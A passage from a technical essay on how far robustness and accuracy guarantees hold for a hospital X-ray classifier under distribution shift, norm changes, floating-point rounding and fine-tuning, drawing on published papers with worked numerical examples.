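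Mangal and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. They treat resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that changes its answer after an invisible adjustment is basing that answer on something other than the disease. They also doubt that anyone can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough for a proof, so a norm is the available substitute. Researchers have extended this approach to some other changes, for instance by limiting the angle of a rotation. These arguments support certification as a way to build and test better classifiers, but they give a hospital weaker grounds for believing that a particular certified scan is untampered.

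The warning about complacency has weaker support. Cullen and colleagues argue partly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising. They present no study of organisations that dropped other protections after obtaining certificates. Mangal and colleagues report that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences, so there may be few such organisations to study.

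The budget is easier to justify when the change comes from equipment and an engineer can measure it. If a scanner's electronic noise has a standard deviation of 0.0004 per pixel, the noise across a million pixels has an l2 norm of about 0.4, which is within a radius of 0.5. If the standard deviation rises to 0.0006, the norm is about 0.6 and the certificate no longer applies.

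## Calculating what remains of a guarantee when an assumption fails

If an assumption behind a guarantee fails, the theorem no longer applies, but a different theorem may still give a limit. It needs the size of the failure as an input. Compare

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error} \le e \qquad \text{with} \qquad \text{error} \le e + c\,v,$$

where $v$ measures how far the real conditions depart from $A$, and $c$ is a constant. When $A$ holds, $v$ is zero and both statements give the limit $e$. When $A$ fails slightly, the statement on the left lapses at once, while the one on the right gives a slightly higher limit.

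Guarantees on error rates and coverage can weaken in proportion like this because they concern averages, which change only a little when a few cases change. A certificate for a single scan lapses entirely once the change to the scan exceeds the certified radius. The main practical difficulty is finding $v$, or at least an upper bound on it.

### A changed mix of cases

Suppose that an epidemic fills the hospital's wards and the share of portable scans rises from 5% to 30%. The classifier is the same as before and still errs on 2% of routine scans and 20% of portable ones. Its overall error rate is now

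$$0.70 \times 2\% + 0.30 \times 20\% = 1.4\% + 6.0\% = 7.4\%,$$

about two and a half times the 2.9% that the provider measured. Each additional percentage point of portable scans adds 0.18 points to the error rate, which is the difference between 20% and 2% multiplied by 0.01. For any number of case types with frequencies $p_k$ and error rates $e_k$, the formula is

$$\text{error} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k.$$

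The formula is an equality, so 7.4% is the error rate the hospital should expect, not a worst case. The 3.8% limit does not apply once portable scans exceed 10%, but the hospital can still calculate the expected error rate for any mix if it knows the two separate error rates and not just the 2.9%.

The new figure is less certain than the old one. If the provider tested 10,000 independent scans, only 500 were portable, so the 20% figure for portable scans has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the 2% figure for other scans. Raising the weight of portable scans from 0.05 to 0.30 increases the standard error of the total from 0.16 points to 0.55, which makes a test that was large enough for the old mix rather small for the new one.

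Engineers who assess conventional software use the same sum. They call the frequencies with which a system will meet each kind of input in use its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. They estimate how often inputs fall into each cell by smoothing the observed data into a continuous distribution, and they estimate the classifier's error rate in each cell by testing it on random inputs from that cell. Then they multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products, carrying the uncertainty of each estimate into the total.

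In one of their examples, the inputs are points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. As with the X-rays, the classifier stays the same and only the cell weights change. If every cell counts equally, the error rate is 0.30%. If the cells are weighted by the operational profile, it is 0.49%, because inputs are most frequent near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier tends to make its errors.

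The method depends on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues list:

- Inputs with different correct answers are at least a certain distance apart, and the existing data are enough to estimate that distance.
- The data represent actual use.
- Every sufficiently small cell has a single correct answer.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
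- The estimates of frequencies and error rates are independent.
- When there are too many cells to examine, the choice of which cells to sample is the main source of uncertainty.

They concede that the assumption about actual use "may not hold in practice", because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the model learns every category. A provider that did this with X-rays might use equal numbers of each diagnosis, so its data would not show how often each diagnosis occurs at the hospital.

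The assumption about random guessing may also matter. The classifier's ordinary test error on the points in the square was 1.8%, more than three times the 0.49% estimate. If the test points came from the same operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity. Dong and colleagues interpret the low error rate within cells as a sign that the model is robust. The rate may instead be low because their method treats the classifier's majority answer as correct in cells that contain no data, so a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell is counted as right.

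The hospital's division into routine and portable scans is much coarser, and the frequencies come from its scanner records. But error rates for broad groups are less stable. If the epidemic brings in sicker patients, portable scans may become harder to read, which would make the 20% out of date as well as the 5%. Smaller groups would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer test cases. For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and then examine only a sample of cells.

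### Coverage when the scores shift

In conformal prediction, the set contains every finding whose score is at most a threshold $t$. Let $P$ be the distribution of the true finding's score among calibration scans and $Q$ its distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_E |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

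"The score is at most $t$" is one such event, and it is exactly the event that the set contains the true finding. Its probability can therefore fall by no more than the distance:

$$Q(S \le t) \;\ge\; P(S \le t) - d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

If the nominal coverage is 90% and the distance is 0.07, the actual coverage is at least 83%. Correia and Louizos (2025) state this bound in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. It requires all the calibration scores to come from $P$ and the new case to be independent of them.

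Suppose portable scans rise from 5% to 12% of the X-ray classifier's cases, while the scores for each kind of scan keep the same distribution. Only 7% of the total probability moves from one kind to the other, so the distance is at most 0.07 and no event's probability can change by more than 7 points. In the earlier example, prediction sets contained the true finding for about 93.8% of routine scans and 20% of portable ones. If those rates persist, actual coverage at the new mix is 0.88 × 93.8% + 0.12 × 20%, or about 85%. At 30% portable scans, the lower bound on coverage falls to 65% and actual coverage to about 72%.

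The bound is lower than the actual coverage because it allows for the worst case, in which the sets always contained the true finding for the cases that disappeared and never contain it for those that replaced them. Coverage can rise after a shift, for instance if the new cases are easier. But a 7-point drop matters more when the target is stricter. It could raise the share of misses from 10% to 17% at a 90% target, and from 1% to 8% at a 99% target.

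Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that doesn't require the calibration cases to come from one distribution or to be independent. Let $Z$ be the sequence of $n$ calibration cases followed by the new case, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence after the new case and calibration case $i$ swap places. $R$ converts each case into its score. For a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$,

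$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i \, d_{TV}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big), \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + 1}.$$

The weights $w_i$ lie between 0 and 1, and setting them all to 1 gives ordinary conformal prediction. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the joint distribution, so every distance is zero and no coverage is lost. Otherwise, the loss depends on how much each swap changes that distribution.

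This more general argument can give a weaker guarantee. After a swap, two positions hold scores with the wrong distribution, and for independent cases whose individual distance is $d$, Barber and colleagues show that the distance between the original and swapped sequences can be as large as $2d - d^2$. A distance of 0.07 then lowers the guarantee by up to 13.5 percentage points, leaving 76.5% instead of 83%. A hospital whose calibration scans all come from one distribution can use the simpler argument and keep the 83% guarantee.

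Barber and colleagues use scores in the bound because scores may change much less than the data. Suppose a new scanner prints a different mark in the corner of every image. The total variation distance between the old and new images is 1, since they can be told apart by the mark alone. But if the classifier ignores the corner, the scores have the same distribution as before and coverage stays at 90%.

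### Giving more weight to recent cases

The weights let a user rely more on calibration cases that resemble the new one. If the data drift over time, a natural choice is $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$ for some $\rho$ below 1, so that each case counts slightly less than the one after it. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores. Suppose that the distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation distance with each new case. Barber and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most

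$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2 points. Ordinary conformal prediction with 999 calibration scans could lose about 10 points under the same drift, because its oldest scans are far out of date. After a single abrupt change $k$ cases ago, the loss with these weights is at most $\rho^k$, however large the change was. This bound is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

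These gains require recent cases with confirmed findings, and relying on fewer cases makes the threshold noisier. With $\rho = 0.99$, the total weight of all past scans is only about 99. If every weight is zero, the bound on lost coverage is zero, but each prediction set must then contain every possible answer. If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights don't reduce the guaranteed coverage.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights with a target coverage of 90%. In simulations with two abrupt changes, average coverage was 83.5% without weights and 88.4% with them, and the weights made the prediction intervals about 14% wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model, coverage reached 90.6% and the intervals were narrower than those from the unweighted method. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, coverage was 85.2% with the standard method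 and 89.0% with the weights. After they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the standard method covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from the order of the data.

The bound is informative only if the distances are small. If most are close to 1, the guaranteed coverage may be below zero. Barber and colleagues say that users need a prior reason to expect a small loss, such as knowing that the drift is gradual. They leave open whether anyone can tell from the data when the loss may be large.

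### Distances that are easier to estimate

Total variation distance is hard to estimate because it depends on every possible event. Correia and Louizos call it impractical without access to the probability densities. Directly comparing two samples doesn't work because finely graded scores rarely repeat. The event "the score is one of the values in the old sample" has frequency 1 in the old sample and about 0 in the new one, so the distance between the samples is close to 1 even if both come from the same hospital in the same week. The limit of 0.07 was easy to calculate from the mix of scans only because the example assumed that the scores for each kind of scan had not changed.

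Correia and Louizos replace total variation with a distance from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For scores, this distance, $W_1$, is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. If every score rises by 0.05, $W_1$ is 0.05. They prove that

$$\int_0^1 \Delta(\alpha)\, d\alpha \;\le\; \Big[\max_s p(s)\Big]\, W_1(P, Q),$$

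where $\Delta(\alpha)$ is the change in coverage at nominal level $1-\alpha$ and $p$ is the density of the calibration scores. With a density of at most 2, the rise of 0.05 could change coverage by no more than 10 points on average. However, the left-hand side is an average over all levels from 0% to 100%, so the change at 90% may be larger. Correia and Louizos also derive bounds for single levels but found them less useful for correcting the prediction sets.

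One of their results needs no labels from the new population. The classifier gives a score to every possible answer, so the true answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. The scan in the earlier example has scores of 0.45 for pneumonia, 0.70 for fluid and 0.85 for no finding, so the true answer's score is between 0.45 and 0.85. The lowest and highest scores from many unlabelled scans form two distributions that enclose the unknown distribution of the true answers' scores. These two distributions give a limit on the average change in coverage. The limit can be loose because it allows for the least likely answer being the true one on every scan.

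Correia and Louizos then choose weights for the calibration cases that make this limit as small as possible. They tested the method with a 90% target on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added fog, noise and other corruptions. At the mildest level, coverage was 78.7% without correction and 92.7% with it. At the most severe level, the correction raised coverage from 29.8% to 74.7%, and the average set grew from about 3 labels to 151 out of 1,000. A variant that encloses the unknown scores less cautiously reached 84.0% at that level, with 266 labels per set, but its enclosing distributions held only in most cases, and there is no proof that they hold. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with natural shifts, the original method and the variant raised coverage from 79.6% to 85.2% and 88.2% respectively.

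These results are measured estimates, and the theorem does not guarantee 74.7% or any other coverage after the correction. Correia and Louizos warn that the correction can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, so they advise checking for a shift first. Coverage also does not measure how informative a prediction set is. A set with 151 labels may contain the right one, but the user learns very little from it.

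Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance instead, which is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions:

$$d_{KS}(P, Q) = \sup_t |P(S \le t) - Q(S \le t)|.$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares score distributions only on events of the form "the score is at most $t$", which are the only events that affect coverage. It is never larger than total variation and is often much smaller. If all scores are independent and continuous, and the calibration scores share one distribution, Paul and Kuchibhotla prove that coverage is at least $1 - \alpha - d_{KS}$, where $d_{KS}$ is the distance between the calibration and test score distributions.

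Paul and Kuchibhotla give an example where the difference is extreme. The $m$ calibration scores are fixed at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and the new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The new score has zero probability of equaling one of the fixed points, so every total variation distance is 1, and the bound for independent scores allows a loss of nearly 200 percentage points. But the cumulative distributions are almost the same, and they obtain coverage of at least $0.9 - 3/(2m)$. For 999 scores, the loss is at most 0.15 points. This result applies to a slightly more cautious version of the procedure, which would use the 934th score as its threshold instead of the 900th.

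To estimate this distance directly, a hospital needs two samples of scores, and calculating the scores of the new scans' true findings requires confirmed diagnoses. A hospital that has those diagnoses can instead count how often its prediction sets contained the true finding. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical utility of such corrections in conformal prediction "debatable". The bounds are more useful in planning, when someone has an independent reason to expect a shift of a certain size.

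### A certificate in the wrong norm

Certificates lapse differently. Suppose that the hospital has an l2 certificate with radius 0.5 but wants protection against an attacker who can change every pixel by a small amount, which is an l-infinity limit. If each of $d$ pixels changes by $\eta$, the l2 size of the change is

$$\sqrt{d\,\eta^2} = \eta\sqrt{d}.$$

To keep this below $r$, $\eta$ must be below $r/\sqrt{d}$. Cullen and colleagues prove the general rule. A certificate of radius $r$ in the $\ell_p$ norm covers all changes up to

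$$r \times \min\big(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\; 1\big)$$

in the $\ell_q$ norm, and some changes just above that size are outside it. For l2 and l-infinity the factor is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Conversion from l2 to l1 leaves the radius at 0.5.

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 50{,}176$, whose square root is 224. The l2 radius of 0.5 therefore converts to an l-infinity radius of 0.5/224, or about 0.0022 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the file stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, this is about 0.57 of a step, which is too small for the file to store. In l-infinity terms, the certificate therefore covers no actual change to the file. Covering every change of up to one step per pixel would require an l2 radius of about 0.88, and covering changes of up to eight steps would require about 7.

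The l2 certificate still guarantees that the answer stays the same if an attacker changes up to 16,256 pixels, about a third of the image, by one step each, whichever pixels the attacker picks. Changing more pixels than that pushes the l2 size above 0.5. The conversion gives such a small number because it must allow for an attacker who changes every pixel.

The certificate guarantees nothing outside its radius, even for a change that is only slightly too large. In randomized smoothing, however, the worst-case vote behind the certificate falls gradually. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an initial vote of 84% for "pneumonia" against a single alternative, the worst-case vote is 58% after a change of size 0.4 and 42% after one of 0.6. But the classifier's answer is whichever finding has the majority, so the guarantee disappears when the change reaches size 0.5.

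The real classifier will probably do better than this. Brightening the whole image by one step has an l2 size of 0.88, at which the vote for "pneumonia" could in principle fall to about 22%. It would fall that far only for the worst-case classifier from the smoothing proof, whose answers, for uniform brightening, depend only on the image's average brightness. A classifier trained to diagnose pneumonia is unlikely to work this way. A lapsed certificate is therefore no evidence that the answer will change, although an attacker who can search for the most damaging change may find one that a change in lighting would never produce.

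### Error on a new population

Sometimes the hospital can't divide its cases into types with known error rates. It may only have the provider's test result and a collection of its own scans without confirmed findings. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved the standard bound for this situation. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers, so let the X-ray classifier answer only "finding" or "no finding". If $H$ is the set of classifiers under consideration, then for every $h$ in $H$

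$$e_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; e_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda.$$

The term $e_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the classifier's error rate in the old population, which the provider has estimated at 2.9%. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the inputs have changed, as far as classifiers in $H$ can detect it. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often the two disagree in the old population and how often they disagree in the new one. Checking whether two classifiers disagree about a scan doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so unlabelled scans are enough to estimate this term if $H$ is not too complex.

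The last term is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $H$ could achieve:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \big[e_{\text{old}}(h') + e_{\text{new}}(h')\big].$$

The proof compares $h$ with this best classifier, $h^*$. If $h$ is wrong about a new scan, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The rate of disagreement among new scans exceeds the rate among old ones by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$. If the two disagree about an old scan, one of them must be wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

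Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new population, because it includes an error rate there. Users of the bound usually assume that $\lambda$ is small, which means that some classifier in $H$ would do well in both populations. Suppose the hospital's radiologists adopt a stricter definition of a finding, and the correct answer changes for 6% of scans. The images are the same as before, so $d_{H\Delta H}$ is zero, and a hospital that looked only at its images would see no reason to expect any change. On each affected scan, any classifier is wrong under either the old definition or the new one, so $\lambda$ is at least 6% and the bound is at least 8.9%. The true new error rate could be anywhere from 3.1%, if all the old errors were on affected scans and now count as correct, to 8.9%, if none were.

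The bound can also be far too pessimistic. When the share of portable scans rises from 5% to 30%, two classifiers that disagree on all portable scans and no others will disagree 25 percentage points more often. If $H$ contains such a pair, the bound is at least 2.9% + 25% = 27.9%, plus $\lambda$, while the weighted sum gives 7.4%. The bound doesn't take into account that the classifier is right about 80% of portable scans, so it allows for errors on all of the additional ones.

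### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The problem with $\lambda$ also affects other methods that estimate accuracy without labels from deployment. Two hospitals could have scans with exactly the same distribution but radiologists who use different definitions, so that the classifier is right about 97% of scans at one hospital and 60% at the other. A procedure that uses only unlabelled scans and the provider's old labelled data receives the same information at both hospitals, so it has no basis for giving different estimates. Any single estimate must be wrong by at least 18.5 percentage points at one of them. More unlabelled scans would not help, because their distribution is the same at both hospitals.

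Therefore, no method can estimate accuracy under arbitrary shift from unlabelled data alone. Every method that appears to do so assumes something about which shifts can occur. The 7.4% figure needed no new diagnoses because it relied on the assumption that the error rates for routine and portable scans had stayed the same. Other methods assume that the relation between images and findings is fixed and give more weight to old cases that resemble new ones. Even if that assumption is true, the weights may be hard to learn. On the most severe corruptions in Correia and Louizos's experiment, such estimated weights raised coverage only from 29.8% to 48.2%.

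Limits are still possible without labels, as Correia and Louizos show with the lowest and highest scores. A range of 0% to 100% is always valid for accuracy, and a proof may narrow it. But in the case of the two hospitals, no valid range can exclude either 97% or 60% unless someone rules out one of the two definitions. Confirmed findings for a fairly small number of scans can rule one out. If 400 scans chosen at random from those now in use had a measured error rate of 7.4%, the margin would be about 2.6 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, whatever had caused the shift.

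## Checking the assumptions before release

Confirmed findings for a few hundred of the hospital's scans would settle most doubts about the model's accuracy, but the hospital may not have any before the purchase. Without them, the provider and the hospital can still check several assumptions using the model, the provider's test data and some of the hospital's own scans. The order of the checks matters, because a good result on those scans is useless if the hospital then runs a different model from the one tested.

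### Is the released system the one that was verified?

The easiest check is to compare the hospital's weights file with the one the provider certified. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, does this in seconds and detects an unannounced update or a damaged copy. But two computers can run identical weights and still produce different scores, because the result of a long sum on a computer depends on the order in which it adds the terms.

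Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common double-precision format has 53 significant binary digits. Above $2^{53}$, or about 9 quadrillion, it can only represent every second whole number. There is no room for $2^{53}+1$, so the computer rounds it to $2^{53}$. As a result,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

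In single precision the gaps begin at $2^{24}$, so $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Each layer of a neural network adds up long lists of products. Graphics processors split these sums among many parallel units, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. It can also vary from one run to the next. Because of rounding, a different order can change the result, usually by a tiny amount, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't cover these differences.

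Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state the problem precisely. Let $f(x)$ be the margin by which the score of the expected answer exceeds the others in exact arithmetic, and let $r(x, E)$ be the set of all values that this margin can take in a computing environment $E$. A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove robustness, normally shows that

$$f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D,$$

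where $D$ contains the allowed changes to the input. The hospital needs a different statement:

$$z \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every } z \in r(x, E).$$

A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network but not for the deployed one. This applies to the interval method described earlier, even when the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For example, if the verifier calculates $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1$, each step is exact and the interval contains only 1. A computer that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had used that order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and contained both results.

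Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BAB, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono and three versions of β-CROWN. They prepared classifiers of handwritten digits whose behaviour depended on the computing environment. The same network could classify 98.11% of the test images correctly on one computer and 0.11% on another. One network's behaviour depended on numerical precision, and no configuration detected it. Three other networks depended on the order of additions. All ten configurations detected the one that was easiest to detect. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono also detected the second easiest, which the researchers attribute to luck, and no configuration detected the hardest.

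Someone has to build this kind of misbehaviour into a network on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that networks nobody has tampered with often change their answers between computers. The risk matters most to a hospital that can't trust everyone who has handled the model. A proof from any of these verifiers would not rule out such hidden behaviour.

### Earlier evidence about rounding, and the possible remedies

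Researchers had already found that rounding can invalidate proofs about networks that nobody had tampered with. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found pairs of nearly identical images that a network classified differently, although the verifier MIPVerify had ruled out any such pair. One image in each pair was a test image with altered brightness. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found similar failures without first altering the test images. For a small digit classifier trained in the ordinary way, they found changes that altered the answer for 9,671 images. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, a method of exact optimization, wrongly certified 1,531 of these, or about 16%. They also attacked randomized smoothing, which is supposed to return a false radius at most 0.1% of the time,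 and report success rates of up to 21%.

These rates count any failure inside the stated radius, however close to its edge. In one of their examples, the rounding error was in the 13th decimal place of the radius. An error that small doesn't matter to a hospital that wants protection against scanner noise of size 0.4 and has a certified radius of 0.5. But subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a general solution, because the error grows with the number of operations and depends on the data. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier that fails even after the radius is reduced by 0.1.

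The proposed remedy is to calculate the radius with interval arithmetic and report only the lower end of the interval. On randomly generated linear classifiers, for which the radius is one short formula, this reduced the share of successful attacks from over 50% to zero. It requires more computation, because adding two intervals takes two additions and multiplying them can take four products. It also doesn't solve the problem of a deployed network that performs its additions in a different order.

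Jia and Rinard wanted verifiers to model their own floating-point arithmetic and that of the deployed network. They noted that solvers extended to give exact or safely rounded results performed poorly, and that nobody had yet applied them to neural networks. A provider could instead fix the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rules, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network. But the provider must know every detail of the hospital's computing environment, and a new graphics card or software library may require a new proof.

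If the order of additions is not fixed, the verifier has to allow for the worst one. Ten numbers can be added one after another in more than 3.6 million orders, and simple rules such as starting with the largest number don't always give the lowest total. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest total is NP-hard in general, which would make an efficient method for all cases unlikely.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of this difficulty. It stores each number as a whole multiple of one small unit, so additions are exact in any order as long as the total stays within range. However, the provider must first round the weights to that unit, which produces a slightly different network whose accuracy must be tested again. The rounded network also needs a suitable verifier, because verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for rounded ones, according to work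 cited by Jin and colleagues.

An easier check is to run the same few thousand scans on the provider's and the hospital's computers and compare the scores. This would reveal a wrong model version or a missing processing step, but it can't rule out differences on other scans or under other settings. One of the order-dependent networks classified 98.11% of images correctly when a graphics processor received them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time. The comparison should therefore use the hospital's everyday settings. Even then, it would not have exposed the network that was hardest to detect, which behaved normally in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried.

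### What fine-tuning does to measured robustness

The hospital may also want the model fine-tuned, which means training it further on new data, such as the hospital's own scans. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a certificate for the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones, and a measured robustness score may change a great deal.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, followed 231 models through fine-tuning, using seven methods and six datasets. They started with an image classifier already trained on 14 million pictures. At intervals they measured each model's accuracy on the new task and its adversarial robustness, the share of test images it still classified correctly after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range.

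On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, four of the methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Adversarial robustness peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this decline. Li and colleagues attribute it to patterns the model learns late in training, which help it predict the right category but which small changes to the image can destroy.

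The trade-off was milder on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories all occur in the original training data, than on a dataset of 200 bird species. Fine-tuning with BitFit, which changes only the network's constant terms, gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness on the two simplest datasets. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, did best on the other three, though its lead over BitFit on Caltech256 was very small.

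Robustness to shifted data followed a different course. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on other styles, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Peak accuracy averaged 73% when they retrained all the weights and 61% when they retrained only the final layer. In this experiment, retraining only the final layer adapted worst to unfamiliar styles, though it may seem the cautious choice.

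The fall from 25% to 10% is a good reason to repeat the robustness tests and the certification after fine-tuning, regardless of who is then legally responsible for the modified model. It does not predict what would happen to a model that developers had trained to resist attacks, because the study did not test any such models.

### Does robustness carry over to shifted data?

Early evidence suggested that robustness to small, deliberate changes may also help a classifier with images from a different source. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. They tested the models on three variants of CIFAR-10: one with common image corruptions, one with newly sampled pictures and one with pictures from a different source. Models with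 higher robust accuracy on the original images tended to have higher ordinary and robust accuracy on all three variants.

A correlation of this kind can help a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't give the chosen model's accuracy on new data. Some of the correlation may reflect general quality, since Croce and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy often rises with robust accuracy. The variants also contain the same ten kinds of object as the original. This evidence doesn't establish whether a model that resists small changes to routine X-rays will read portable ones well, so a provider who wants to claim that it will should test it on them.

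Such a test also needs more than one level of severity. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits at ten levels, each raising the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They trained models on the clean images and those with the mildest noise, using the ordinary method and more than 20 others intended to improve performance on unfamiliar data. The table gives results for small networks, tracking the three models from each method that performed best at level 4 through the next two levels.

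| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

CAD and Mixup, two of the special methods, look equally good at level 4, but Mixup leads by about 5 percentage points at level 5 and by more than 10 at level 6. A test that stopped at level 4 would have missed this gap. Ordinary training loses 30 points between one level and the next.

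A larger network did not make the comparison more dependable. With ResNet-50, a standard network about 70 times the size of the small one, ordinary training scored 97.4% at level 4 and Mixup 85.4%, the reverse of their order on the small network. The ResNet-50 score under ordinary training then fell to 54.8% at level 6. Li and colleagues examined which parts of the image influenced two of the small models. The model from ordinary training relied on local details, which noise easily destroys, while the CAD model relied more on the overall shape of the digit.

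Testing only under severe conditions isn't safe either. Li and colleagues found that training on strongly shifted images sometimes made models robust to all milder shifts, but in other cases it helped little or even reduced accuracy under them. Large pre-trained models could also lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy under a mild shift if they had rarely seen that kind of shift in training.

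*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to more realistic pictures than noisy digits and to more than 40 classifiers. It used an image generator to produce 14 kinds of shift, including snow, fog and painting style, at five levels of severity. The classifiers' rankings again depended on the severity. For example, one standard model did better than its rivals under a low level of the painting-style shift and worse under high levels, although the order did not change with severity under the cartoon shift.

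For each image, Dünkel and colleagues also recorded the failure point, which is the lowest severity at which the classifier gives a wrong answer:

$$s = \min\{S : f(X(S)) \ne c\}.$$

Here $X(S)$ is the image at severity $S$ and $c$ is the correct category. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, while most failures in the cartoon shift occurred around one severity level. A provider could use failure points to set the limits of an operational design domain, for instance by excluding scans with more blur than the level at which failures become common.

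At high severity, an image generator may no longer produce the intended object, so Dünkel and colleagues filtered the results automatically. A user study suggested that about 1% of the remaining pictures were still wrong. They also compared pictures of generated weather with real photographs, and one classifier did better on the generated pictures, even at the highest severity they tried. They suspect that real photographs taken in bad weather differ in other ways too, such as image quality. If so, a test that isolates one shift would help find the cause of a failure but would overestimate how well the classifier will do in deployment.

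The choice of model also depends on how often each severity occurs. Suppose that classifier A errs on 5%, 10% and 15% of scans with mild, moderate and severe blur, and classifier B on 2%, 3% and 25%. Both average 10% across the three severities, so the average alone gives a hospital no basis for choosing between them. In a hospital where 60% of scans have mild blur, 30% moderate and 10% severe, A would err on 7.5% of scans and B on 4.6%. If the mild and severe shares were swapped, A would err on 12.5% and B on 16.1%.

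### Does the model suit this hospital's data?

If the hospital has archived scans with confirmed findings, it can run the classifier on a random sample of them and count the errors. Checking the classifier is harder if the hospital has only scans, without confirmed findings. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this case.

1. The provider sets aside two collections of scans with known findings. One is the test set, and the other serves only to build the filter. The hospital supplies a representative sample of its own scans without findings.
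2. For every scan, the provider calculates 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as the probability of its preferred answer and the gap between its two highest scores.
3. Using the collection reserved for the filter, the provider fits a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) that converts the signals into a probability that the classifier's answer is correct.
4. It applies this model to the test set and to the hospital's sample. The average probability in each is an estimate of the classifier's accuracy there.
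5. The parties choose a margin $m$, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. A statistical test then decides whether the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the hospital's average is no more than $m$ below the provider's.

If $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $\mu_{\text{user}}$ are the true averages in the two populations, the test starts from the pessimistic hypothesis

$$H_0: \mu_{\text{user}} < \mu_{\text{test}} - m.$$

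The filter returns "suitable" only if it can reject this hypothesis, usually at a significance level of 5%. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", never "unsuitable". An inconclusive result can mean either that the model performs too badly or that the sample is too small.

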